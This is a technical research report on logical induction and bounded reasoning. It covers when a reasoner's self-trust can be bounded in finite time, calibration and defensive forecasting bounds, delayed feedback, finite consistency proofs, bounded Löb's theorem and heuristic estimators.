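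The proposition concerns all theorems at once, but logical inductors can do much better on a single sequence of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a fast program lists computer programs that all halt, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts" tends to 1, however long those programs run. There is therefore some day N from which the probability always stays within 0.01 of 1. A one-line program that prints N computes this date, even if nobody knows what N is. A proof of uncomputability needs an infinite family of cases, so it cannot apply to one sequence and one margin.

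The proof also does not apply to every infinite family. A program can determine any digit of pi, so a computable date for sentences of the form "the kth digit of pi is a 7" would not let us decide anything we couldn't decide already. The proposition does not rule out such a date, but it does not provide one either.

The proposition is about dates, and whether it extends to the number of mistakes depends on which mistakes we count. A variation on the proof worked out here shows that no program can compute, for every theorem, a limit on the number of days its price is 1 − ε or less. If one could, we could replace the search for a late low price with a count of all the low prices, and stop when the count passed the limit for some margin 1/b. This procedure would stop for every unprovable sentence, because its price stays low forever at some margin, and would never stop for a provable one.

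This argument does not cover a sequence of sentences already known to be theorems, where each sentence's price is checked only once, on its own day. It also does not cover a count of mistakes that starts only after the deductive process has proved the sentence. The argument therefore leaves a mistake bound possible in both cases.

The proof does not carry over to the self-trust gap. The gap tends to zero for sequences of provable and unprovable sentences alike, so knowing when it becomes small wouldn't tell us which sentences are provable. The gap can also be zero long before the reasoner assigns a theorem an accurate probability.

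The discussion of convergence rates in "Logical Induction" contains no theorem about when the gap settles. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between an inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge, but they leave others to quantify it. They note that even their own algorithm's running time is unspecified, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers.

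### Dating the gap from the reasoner's program

Closure under finite perturbations does allow a negative answer for the gap itself. We derived the following argument for this report. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation that lets us write a program with access to its own complete text.

Suppose the sequence of sentences is fixed, the later day is always tomorrow, and we have a *dating program* that takes the text of any logical inductor and returns a day after which the size of that inductor's self-trust gap stays below 0.5. We can then write a reasoner R that, on each day n, runs the dating program on R's own text for n steps. Until the program returns a date, R posts the prices of the standard algorithm. Once it does, R chooses a single day that is still to come and lies after that date, and on that day it posts prices with a gap of size 1, like those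 in the day 23 example. On all other days, R posts the standard prices.

R's prices differ from those of the standard algorithm on at most one day, so R is a logical inductor. The dating program must therefore return a date for R. But R has a gap of size 1 on a day after that date, so the date is wrong. So no dating program returns a correct date for every logical inductor, even for a single sequence of sentences and a margin as wide as 0.5.

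R is a contrived reasoner, and the argument about it doesn't rule out learning something about less contrived ones. Someone might fix the order of the traders in the standard algorithm and work out a date for one sequence by studying those traders. There might also be a fixed inductor for which a program can turn any suitable sequence of questions into a date, but neither the argument about R nor the proposition about theorems settles whether one exists.

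### Reading today's gap

The reasoner can still measure the gap on any day, because both expectations in it are averages of prices the reasoner has already computed for that day. It doesn't need to wait for the later day or work out its price on that later day, even if the later day is Ack(n,n).

Suppose that on day 4 the price of φ is 0.55. The sentences "tomorrow's price of φ exceeds 0", "exceeds 0.25", "exceeds 0.5" and "exceeds 0.75" have prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected price tomorrow is their average, 0.6, so the gap is 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05.

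With only four sentences, the average is coarse. An inductor that was certain tomorrow's price would be 0.55 would assign 1 to the first three sentences and 0 to the last, so its expectation would be 0.75. This rounding can overstate the expectation by up to 1/n on day n. So a gap of −0.2 on day 4 is compatible with perfect knowledge of tomorrow's price, but the same gap on day 1,000 is not.

A reasoner can compute its self-trust gap and still have an unreliable opinion about it. The probability it assigns to the sentence "my self-trust gap today is below 0.1" may be badly wrong, even though anyone can check the sentence against the reasoner's list of current probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate, but again only in the limit and only for sequences of sentences that a fast program can generate. A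 reasoner that wants to know today's gap should calculate it by subtraction and ignore the probability it assigns to the sentence.

The reasoner can also keep a running guess at the convergence date: the most recent day on which the gap exceeded a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.05 and the gap has exceeded it on days 3, 8 and 210, the guess stays at day 210 until the gap exceeds 0.05 again. Because the gap tends to zero, the guess changes only finitely many times and is eventually correct. But the reasoner can never confirm that the guess is final, because however long the gap has stayed within the margin, it could still exceed it on a later day.

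A long record of small gaps does not guarantee that later gaps will be small. If somebody sets every price used in the calculation to 0.5 for the first million days, the gap is zero on each of those days, but it may be as large as 1 on day 1,000,001. Even if the gap were guaranteed to stay small, the later prices could still be inaccurate.

### The limiting prices

A reasoner that posted a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would not need to know when its prices settle, but it would be exploitable, which a logical inductor is not. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that any reasoner that posts the same prices every day is exploitable.

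The proof uses statements about an infinite string of bits that the deductive process never settles. There are 2ᵐ possible beginnings of length m. Exactly one of them is right, so their prices add up to 1, and at least one has a price of 2⁻ᵐ or less. Each day, the trader sells whatever it bought the day before and spends one dollar on the next beginning in a list of them all. Because prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and never risks more than that. But when it buys a beginning of length 20 priced at 2⁻²⁰ dollars or less, it gets at least a million shares, which are worth at least a million dollars in a world where that beginning is right. Its possible gains grow without limit as it buys longer beginnings.

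Appel's example of such statements used claims about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A commenter pointed out that some of these claims imply others, so not every string of bits describes a possible world, and proposed using self-referential sentences instead.

In the world where this trader does best, its holdings are worth −$1 on most days and occasionally jump to an enormous value. Appel took this as a sign that the criterion may be too strict, and suggested two ways to relax it. One would count a trader as exploiting the market only if its gains are unlimited across a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the gains to tend to infinity instead of jumping occasionally. The commenter sketched an argument that no constant prices would satisfy the second version either. Under the present definition, a reasoner whose beliefs have settled completely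 is not a logical inductor, so meeting the criterion cannot be a sign that a reasoner's beliefs have settled.

The limits can differ widely from one inductor to another. For any probability distribution over infinite bit strings, any finite list of prefixes and any margin of error, some universal inductor has limiting probabilities within that margin of the distribution's on every prefix in the list. To build it, we add a trader to the usual construction with a much larger budget than the others. This trader buys whenever a price is below its target and sells whenever it is above.

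A comment under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* notes that each logical inductor has a program, so there are only countably many inductors and therefore only countably many limits. These limits are spread among all possible distributions much as the fractions are spread among the real numbers. The post "universal inductors" raises, but does not answer, the question of whether any two limits must stay within some constant factor of each other on every beginning, however long.

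The same construction works for logical inductors over arithmetic. For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, one inductor's probability can converge to about 0.1 and another's to about 0.9. When queried about the sentence every day, each inductor comes to predict, correctly, that its probability will stay roughly the same.

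## What finite-time bounds does forecasting with feedback provide?

Some forecasters have explicit numerical guarantees at specific times, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. These forecasters learn the answer to each question before they face the next one, an advantage that a reasoner working on hard theorems lacks. Their guarantees cover only averages over many forecasts.

### Calibration error

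A forecaster announces a probability in each of T rounds and then learns whether the event occurred. Let n(p) be the number of rounds in which it announced p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event occurred. The standard measure of calibration error, which Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) use in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, is

calerr(T) = the sum over all p of |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

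Suppose a weather forecaster says 30% on ten days, four of them rainy, and 80% on five days, three of them rainy. The two terms are |4 − 3| and |3 − 4|, so the calibration error is 2, or about 0.13 a day.

The calibration error also limits how much a bettor can win, by an argument worked out here. Suppose a bettor trades at most one ticket a round at the forecaster's prices and decides what to do from the price alone. Buying a ticket on every 30% day costs $3 and brings in $4. Selling one on every 80% day brings in $4 and costs $3. The total profit of $2 equals the calibration error, and no other rule of this kind does better, even with hindsight. So if the error is small, such a bettor could not have gained much by disagreeing with the forecasts.

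A good record doesn't by itself justify relying on the next forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) points out that we can't determine from past outcomes alone how well their average predicts the next one. We also have to assume that the process behind the outcomes stays stable. A theorem about the forecaster's method can replace this assumption. If the method keeps its expected total error over any k rounds below k^(2/3) when started afresh, we can restart it today and the same bound applies to the next k forecasts, whatever happened before. The expected average error is then at most 0.01 over the next million forecasts and at most 0.1 over the next thousand. For the next forecast alone the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

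Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% every day in the first half and 0% every day in the second.

### How fast the error can shrink

In 1998, Foster and Vohra gave a method whose expected calibration error over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3) against any opponent. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, describes one way to obtain this rate. The forecaster uses only m evenly spaced probabilities. Rounding to this grid adds an error of order T/m, and the method keeps the remaining error to order √(mT). With a million rounds and m = 100, both errors are 10,000. Reducing m to 10 would raise the rounding error to 100,000, and increasing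 m to 10,000 would raise the remaining error to the same amount. The best total is therefore of order 10,000, or 0.01 per round, before constant factors.

Fair coin flips force an error of order √T on any method, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. For a long time this was the best lower bound. Qiao and Valiant, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020), raised it to order T^0.528, or about 1,470. Their opponent picks its probabilities so that later rounds can't repair earlier errors, and it stops early if the error is already large. Dagan and colleagues raised the bound again to T^0.54389, or about 1,830, with an opponent whose choices don't depend on the forecasts.

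The same paper gave the first improvement on Foster and Vohra's upper bound in more than two decades, but without specifying how much the exponent falls. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. They prove a bound of order T^0.662942288. For a million rounds, this is about 9,500 before constants, which would be 5% lower than the T^(2/3) bound if the constants were equal. Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to run it. Zhang's method also has an exponent slightly below 2/3 and runs in polynomial time, but its running time is of order T^(7/2) × log T, or about 2 × 10^22 steps for a million rounds before constants.

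These newer methods improve their calibration record partly by choosing forecasts that offset past errors. Suppose it has rained on more than 30% of the days when the forecaster announced a 30% chance. On a day when the chance of rain is 20%, the forecaster can deliberately announce 30%, because that day will probably be dry and bring the record back towards 30%. This lowers the calibration error but makes that day's forecast less accurate. Someone who needs an accurate probability for a single event can therefore be worse off with the forecaster that has the better bound.

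### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

All these bounds assume that the opponent chooses each outcome without seeing the current forecast. An opponent who sees it can make the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Forecasters avoid this by choosing at random between several probabilities. Randomising doesn't help with a sentence such as "my price today is below 0.5", because its truth depends on the price the reasoner actually posts.

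In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) solve this problem by grouping nearby forecasts. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, 80 of them rainy. The ordinary calibration error is about 100 in total, or about 1/3 per day. But all 300 forecasts were close to 30%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecaster is *smoothly calibrated*.

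Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can achieve smooth calibration without randomising, even if the opponent sees every forecast first. If the opponent makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, and half the days will be rainy. For sentences that are true only when their price is below a threshold, a logical inductor's prices also end up close to that threshold, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

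For smooth calibration, the best possible rate is now known up to a constant. The smooth calibration error is the most a bettor could have won by trading at most one ticket a round, with an order that changes by at most a hundredth of a ticket for each one-cent change in price. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows that an opponent can force an expected error of at least 9√T/155 over T rounds, or about 58 when T is a million. Fair coin flips would not force this much error, because a forecaster can shade its forecasts slightly to cancel earlier errors. The opponent instead shifts the probability of the event in the direction of the forecaster's accumulated error, which makes that error harder to cancel.

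A deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gives an upper bound. For any sequence of T outcomes, changing its forecasts by at most 2√T + 1 in total would make them perfectly calibrated. The bound has no unspecified constant, and over a million rounds it is 2,001, or an average change of about 0.002 per forecast.

### Setting forecasts against a bettor

*Defensive forecasting* is a simple way to obtain such bounds. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed it in 2005, although *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the essential idea to Levin. In each round, a bettor first announces how many tickets it will buy at every possible price, where a negative number means selling. The forecaster then posts a price, and the outcome follows. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) prove in *Defensive Forecasting* that if the bettor's order varies continuously with the price,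 the forecaster can always prevent the bettor from gaining.

The proof is a rule for setting the price. If the bettor would trade nothing at some price, the forecaster posts that price. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster posts $1, and a ticket bought for $1 can't make a profit. If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster posts $0. For example, suppose a bettor's order at price p is the sum of 3 × (0.7 − p) and 0.3 − p. The bettor buys below 0.6 and sells above it, so the forecaster posts 0.6. The forecaster can find the price by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth.

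Vovk and colleagues tried a version of the method on 1,000 simulated fair coin flips. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly forecasts the share of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When they then added 1,000 ones, the forecasts rose again, pausing around 0.5.

To get a bound from this rule, we choose a fixed list of k tests. Each test gives a round a weight between 0 and 1, which must vary continuously with the forecast, and keeps a running total of weight × (outcome − forecast). Let Q be the sum of the squares of these totals. In each round, Q changes by two amounts:

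- The first is twice the gain of a bettor whose order is the sum of each test's weight times its running total. The forecaster sets its price against this bettor, so this amount is never positive.
- The second is the sum of the squares of the new errors, which is at most k.

After T rounds, Q is therefore at most kT, and no running total is larger than √(kT). Perdomo and Recht prove this in a more general form. With 100 tests and a million rounds, each running total is at most 10,000, so each test's average error is at most 0.01. This bound on the average has no hidden constant and keeps shrinking, so every average stays within 0.01 from then on. Anyone can therefore calculate, before the first round, when the averages will be within a given tolerance, though the guarantee applies only to averages.

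How useful a finite-time bound is depends on the tests it covers. Suppose the only test gives every round a weight of 1, so it compares the average forecast with the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that the rule then forecasts with complete certainty that the previous outcome will repeat, and that the two averages differ by at most 1/T after T rounds. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, this forecaster is completely wrong every day and still passes the test.

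### A finite version of self-trust

The soft conditions in the self-trust theorem for logical inductors are continuous, so we can use one as a test. The following calculation is worked out here. Take the condition "the price is above 0.95", switched on gradually over a small interval, as the only test. Let N be the total weight it gives to the first T rounds. The bound says that the weighted number of true answers is at least the weighted sum of the prices minus √T. Every price that counts is above 0.95, so

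weighted number of true answers ≥ 0.95 × N − √T.

If T is a million and N is 20,000, at least 18,000 of these answers (90%) are true. If N is only 1,000, the right-hand side is −50, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem for logical inductors has the same weakness when the later prices are improbable.

A reasoner that knows it will set its later prices this way can prove the bound before the first round. Its trust in those prices over the whole run is then warranted, because the bound counts answers that are in fact true. But it has no reason to trust any particular price.

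A logical inductor sets its prices in a similar way, by searching for prices at which a combined continuous trader can gain almost nothing. The argument about Q requires a fixed list of tests and an outcome in every round, but a logical inductor's list of traders grows forever, and those traders may hold shares for a very long time before the deductive process settles them.

Longer lists of tests take more rounds. The forecaster needs k/ε² rounds to bring its average error on each of k tests below ε, so 10,000 tests at a precision of 0.01 take 100 million rounds. The tests may use any information available when the forecaster sets its price, such as the subject of the question. They can't use the slow program of the examiner who asks only about digits that are 7s, so even with this bound, the forecaster is as vulnerable to that examiner as a logical inductor is.

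### Many outcomes at once

The halving search works because a forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single number. With more possible answers, the forecast is a list of probabilities. A forecaster who works in steps of one percentage point has 101 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no question and about four trillion for a question with ten possible answers. Takemura's lemma, stated in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, extends defensive forecasting to much larger sets of outcomes, but the existence of a suitable forecast doesn't mean that a fast program can find one.

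*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) gives evidence that no algorithm can efficiently achieve weak calibration in general. Foster and Hart show that weak calibration is essentially equivalent to smooth calibration. Suppose an algorithm could reduce the weak calibration error to a fixed power of ε, at every precision ε, in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of possible outcomes. A randomised program could then find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and most researchers doubt that any program can always find one in polynomial time.

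Hazan and Kakade use the forecaster to play the game. In each round it forecasts both players' moves, and each player draws a move that is nearly a best reply to the forecast of the other player's move. If the forecasts are calibrated, they must match these replies. Each player's forecast strategy is then nearly a best reply to the other's, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

Ten related sentences can have up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. The hardness result suggests that a reasoner has no fast general method for calibrating joint forecasts of such sentences to high precision. It can still forecast the sentences one at a time, but its probabilities may then violate the logical relations between them.

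### When the answers come late

If every answer arrives D rounds late, the forecaster can rotate through D + 1 copies of the defensive method, so that each copy has the answer to its last question before it forecasts again. Each copy handles T/(D + 1) rounds, so its error on any test is at most √(kT/(D + 1)). Summing over the copies gives a total error of at most √(kT(D + 1)), a bound calculated for this report. With 100 tests, a million rounds and a delay of 99 rounds, the bound on the average error is 0.1, compared with 0.01 without the delay. Lowering it to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds, or about a trillion if the delay is a million rounds.

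Delay has a similar effect on *regret*, the amount by which a learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret when an opponent chooses the outcomes but only adds to it when the outcomes are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds the regret due to delay by a multiple of √d, where d is the sum of all the delays. The bound covers learners who see only the loss of the option they chose.

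If each of a million answers arrives 100 rounds late, the total delay d is 100 million and its square root is 10,000, which gives a bound of 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. With delays of 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.1 per round. If the delays grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, d grows like T² and its square root like T, so the bound per round does not shrink as T increases.

Delayed feedback weakens less demanding guarantees less. For example, a forecaster may only need a chosen share of outcomes, say 10%, to fall outside its announced ranges. It can widen its next range a little after each miss and narrow it a little after each success. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves that, after T rounds, the actual share of misses differs from the chosen one by at most b/(ηT) + τ/T, where b is the width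 of the interval containing all possible outcomes, η is the size of the adjustment and τ is the delay. With b = 1, η = 0.01, a million rounds and a delay of 10,000, this bound is about 0.01. Rotating defensive forecasters gives a weaker bound of 0.1 for the same delay, even with a single test.

Calibration guarantees that hold for many groups of cases at once can also allow for delayed answers. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) derives such guarantees from any learning algorithm whose regret stays low under the same delays. For hard theorems, however, the delays may be unbounded, and some sentences never receive an answer.

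*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) uses a coin example to show why unlimited delay is a problem even when the outcomes are random. A forecaster must predict the first coin flip once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and it learns how each coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which under squared error gives a quarter of the largest possible loss. The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, a gambler who has always predicted heads with certainty has lost at most about a tenth of the largest possible total and is ahead of the best forecaster. Whenever it lands tails, a gambler who has always predicted tails is ahead instead. No forecaster can keep its average regret against both gamblers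 close to zero. Theorems can produce the same pattern if thousands of questions depend on one unsettled conjecture.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor avoid the problem by comparing forecasters only on a subset of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one in the subset has arrived. Their algorithm eventually matches an optimal forecaster if one is on its list. In the coin example, however, each coin supplies only one useful comparison, so twenty comparisons need twenty coins, and the twentieth alone takes up 10^19 rounds. They prove a bound on the convergence time for a finite list of forecasters, under assumptions about how long answers take and how often the forecasters disagree, but they remark that calling the bound "weak" would be an understatement.

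### Checking trust without the answers

Tomorrow's price can serve as feedback even for a theorem that nobody ever settles. Defensive forecasting also works when the outcome is any number between 0 and 1, so a reasoner can use it to forecast the price it will give each day's question on the following day. With one test and a one-day delay, the average error after a million days is at most √2/1,000, or about 0.0014, by this report's own calculation. The bound applies to the reasoner's forecasts of its later prices and doesn't show that those prices are accurate.

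A related check uses only the record of past prices. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. The movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the detective's fingerprint test, both are 0.12.

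Suppose a reasoner's probability for a conjecture goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.9, and then to 1 when a proof appears. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51, while the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. The movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.26, but one such path doesn't prove that the reasoner isn't Bayesian, because a Bayesian's evidence can also happen to point in different directions.

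A little algebra, worked out here, shows what a persistent excess would mean. When the probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

The right-hand side is the profit of a trader who buys 1 − 2p shares today and sells them tomorrow. This trader buys when the price is below 50 cents and sells short when it is higher. On the path above, its profits are 0, 0.24, 0.10 and −0.08, which add up to the same 0.26.

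If the excess averages well above zero over many paths, prices tend to move back towards 50 cents after moving away from it. The reasoner's present price then differs predictably from the average of its later prices. It could improve its present prices by moving them towards 50 cents, so it shouldn't treat them as its best estimates of what it will think later. If there is a persistent shortfall instead, prices tend to continue away from 50 cents, and the reasoner reacts too little. In a logical inductor, the running total of the excess can't grow without limit while losses stay bounded, because an efficiently computable trader could collect it. But the total can still be large on any given date.

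An average excess is stronger evidence when it comes from more independent paths. If the excess on individual paths typically differs from its average by 0.3, then an average of 0.02 over 100 independent paths could easily be chance, since the standard error is 0.03. Over 10,000 independent paths the standard error is 0.003, and the same average would be strong evidence against chance. Paths that all respond to one new theorem are not independent, so they provide less evidence.

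The equality also holds only in the Bayesian's own expectation. If its initial probabilities were wrong, the actual average movement can differ from the average fall in uncertainty, even if it updated perfectly. Suppose a reasoner prices each ticket on a digit of pi at 30 cents, and a tenth of the tickets pay. When it computes the digits, the average movement is 0.13 and the average fall in uncertainty is 0.21, so the test detects the mispricing. At a price of 50 cents, both figures would be 0.25 and the test would miss the error, although the price would be even further from the correct 10 cents.

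## Do other accounts of bounded reasoning achieve finite self-trust?

Calibration bounds come from checking forecasts against answers, so they help little when a reasoner has few answers to check. Researchers have also studied reasoners that rely on proofs, heuristic arguments, a known distribution of questions, or partial models of their environment. Some of these accounts give exact figures at a finite time.

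### Trusting proofs not yet found

A reasoner that believes only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms T, such as Peano arithmetic, can trust its later beliefs only if it trusts proofs it hasn't found yet. Löb's theorem limits this trust. If T proves "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true", then T proves φ. So the reasoner can't establish in advance that any proof of φ will be sound unless it can prove φ anyway. When φ is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

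This impossibility disappears if we only consider proofs up to a given length, but proving consistency may then take a very long proof. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from T has n symbols or fewer". If T is consistent, it proves Con(n) for every n, because one can list all strings of up to n symbols and check that none of them proves a contradiction. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, and so does the length of this proof. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether there are shorter proofs, with length polynomial in n.

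Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the answer, much of it his own work. Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. Pudlák showed that a polynomial number of symbols is enough for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory. For some theories with finitely many axioms, the bounds are close if the proof system allows naming an object after proving that it exists. The length of the shortest proof is then at least order n/log² n and at most order n. For n equal to a million, these bounds are about 2,500 and a million symbols, ignoring constant factors.

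The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. For each n there is a sentence meaning "I have no proof of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, and any proof of it has more than n symbols. T can derive it from Con(n) in a short proof, so a proof of Con(n) can't be very short. Friedman's bound implies Gödel's theorem, because if T could prove its consistency for all lengths at once, it could prove Con(n) in only about log n symbols by substituting the number n.

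The upper bound uses the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. T can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity. It can then prove that the axioms are true in this sense, that each step of a proof preserves truth, and that "0 = 1" isn't true. A proof of polynomial length is too short to check all shorter candidate proofs one by one because, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes, their number is exponential in n. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) restates the bounds but describes the argument as such an exhaustive check, which can't be literally right.

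An example constructed for this report shows how Con(n) supports trust in later beliefs. Suppose the reasoner will one day write a million-symbol proof in T that some composite number is prime. T can also prove that the number is composite, by a single multiplication. Together, the two proofs form a proof of a contradiction slightly longer than a million symbols. A reasoner that has proved Con(n) for that length therefore knows today that it will never make this mistake. The same reasoning covers every claim that, if false, could be refuted by a short calculation.

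This guarantee has a definite size and applies to each individual proof. But by the bounds above, to trust proofs of length n, the reasoner has to write a proof whose length is at least a fixed power of n, and possibly about n.

It also has to trust T already. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including Con(n), and Pudlák remarks that a consistency proof in a theory we don't already believe to be consistent would be useless. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a hypothetical sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only finite statements such as Con(n) meaningful and may accept only a weaker system than Peano arithmetic. Pudlák and others conjecture that in such weaker systems the proofs of Con(n) grow faster than any polynomial. If so, a proof that Ulphia accepts will exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and she may still think it worth looking for longer ones.

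A reasoner that expects to adopt new axioms has a similar problem. Suppose it uses a theory T today and will add the axiom "T is consistent" tomorrow. Today it wants to prove that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements. He expects conjectures of this kind to be extremely difficult to prove, because they imply that P ≠ NP. But Pavel Hrubeš found that certain theories do have polynomial-length proofs of this kind when the new axiom is a particular sentence they can't prove. "Short Proofs for Slow Consistency" gives such proofs for Peano arithmetic when the new axiom is a weaker statement called slow consistency.

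### Löb's theorem with a length limit

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited memory and speed. The adapted theorem concerns a family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3), .... Suppose T proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

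Critch applies this theorem to programs that can write proofs about one another. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit set by k, that the other will cooperate. If "both programs cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate. This if-then statement is what the theorem assumes, so the theorem implies that both programs cooperate for large enough k. Earlier schemes made each program check whether the other was identical to it, so a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation.

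The length limit has a less welcome consequence for self-trust, sketched below. Suppose T has an L-symbol proof of "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ is true". Let ψ be a sentence meaning "if this sentence has a proof of at most j symbols, then φ is true", where j is a suitable small power of k, such as its cube root.

If ψ has a proof of at most j symbols, we can combine that proof with a verification of its length to get a proof of φ in T. The length of this new proof is polynomial in j, so it is less than k if j is small enough. By the original assumption, φ is then true. We can formalize this argument in T, which gives a proof of ψ with little more than L symbols. If that is fewer than j, ψ has a proof of the required length, and φ follows.

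So if φ isn't provable, L must be at least about j. When φ is "0 = 1", this gives Friedman's lower bound again. A reasoner can't use a short proof to endorse all of its much longer proofs of an unprovable sentence, because the short proof would let it prove that sentence.

### The inductor's confidence in consistency

A logical inductor can become confident about far longer proofs. By the earlier theorem on finite consistency, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of Ack(n,n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. A proof of that statement would need at least Ack(n,n)^ε symbols. The price can approach 1 without the inductor finding such a proof, because the statement is short and belongs to a sequence of theorems that a fast program can write down.

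Garrabrant and colleagues also prove this for theories stronger than the inductor's own. For example, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to trust standard set theory for proofs of any computable length, if that theory is consistent. They call these two results unimpressive by themselves, since an algorithm that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would also satisfy them. But an inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then.

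All three results hold in the limit. Since a logical inductor's prices can be arbitrary on any finite number of days, its price for the statement about Ack(20,20) on day 20 may be zero. By contrast, if T is sound, a proof of Con(1,000,000) rules out short contradictions from the day the reasoner finishes it.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they can't calculate. For example, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a stretch of a trillion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study algorithms that would make such estimates systematically. A *heuristic estimator* G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). The arguments may be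 proofs, partial calculations or less rigorous considerations.

In their main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each digit has an expected value of 4.5 when nothing is known about it, so the initial estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument, showing that the next digit is 4, brings it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

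Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their first formal version is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's estimate of what it would estimate with more arguments equals its present estimate. For example, before it is given the argument about √101, its estimate of its next estimate should be 90, even though the next estimate will be 90.5. In the terms used for logical inductors, the self-trust gap is exactly zero for every expression and every finite set of arguments.

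Their second version, *error orthogonality*, requires

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

for any expressions X and Y, where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. Roughly, no estimate that uses only arguments in Π should help to predict the error of G(Y | Π). If one did, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the other one.

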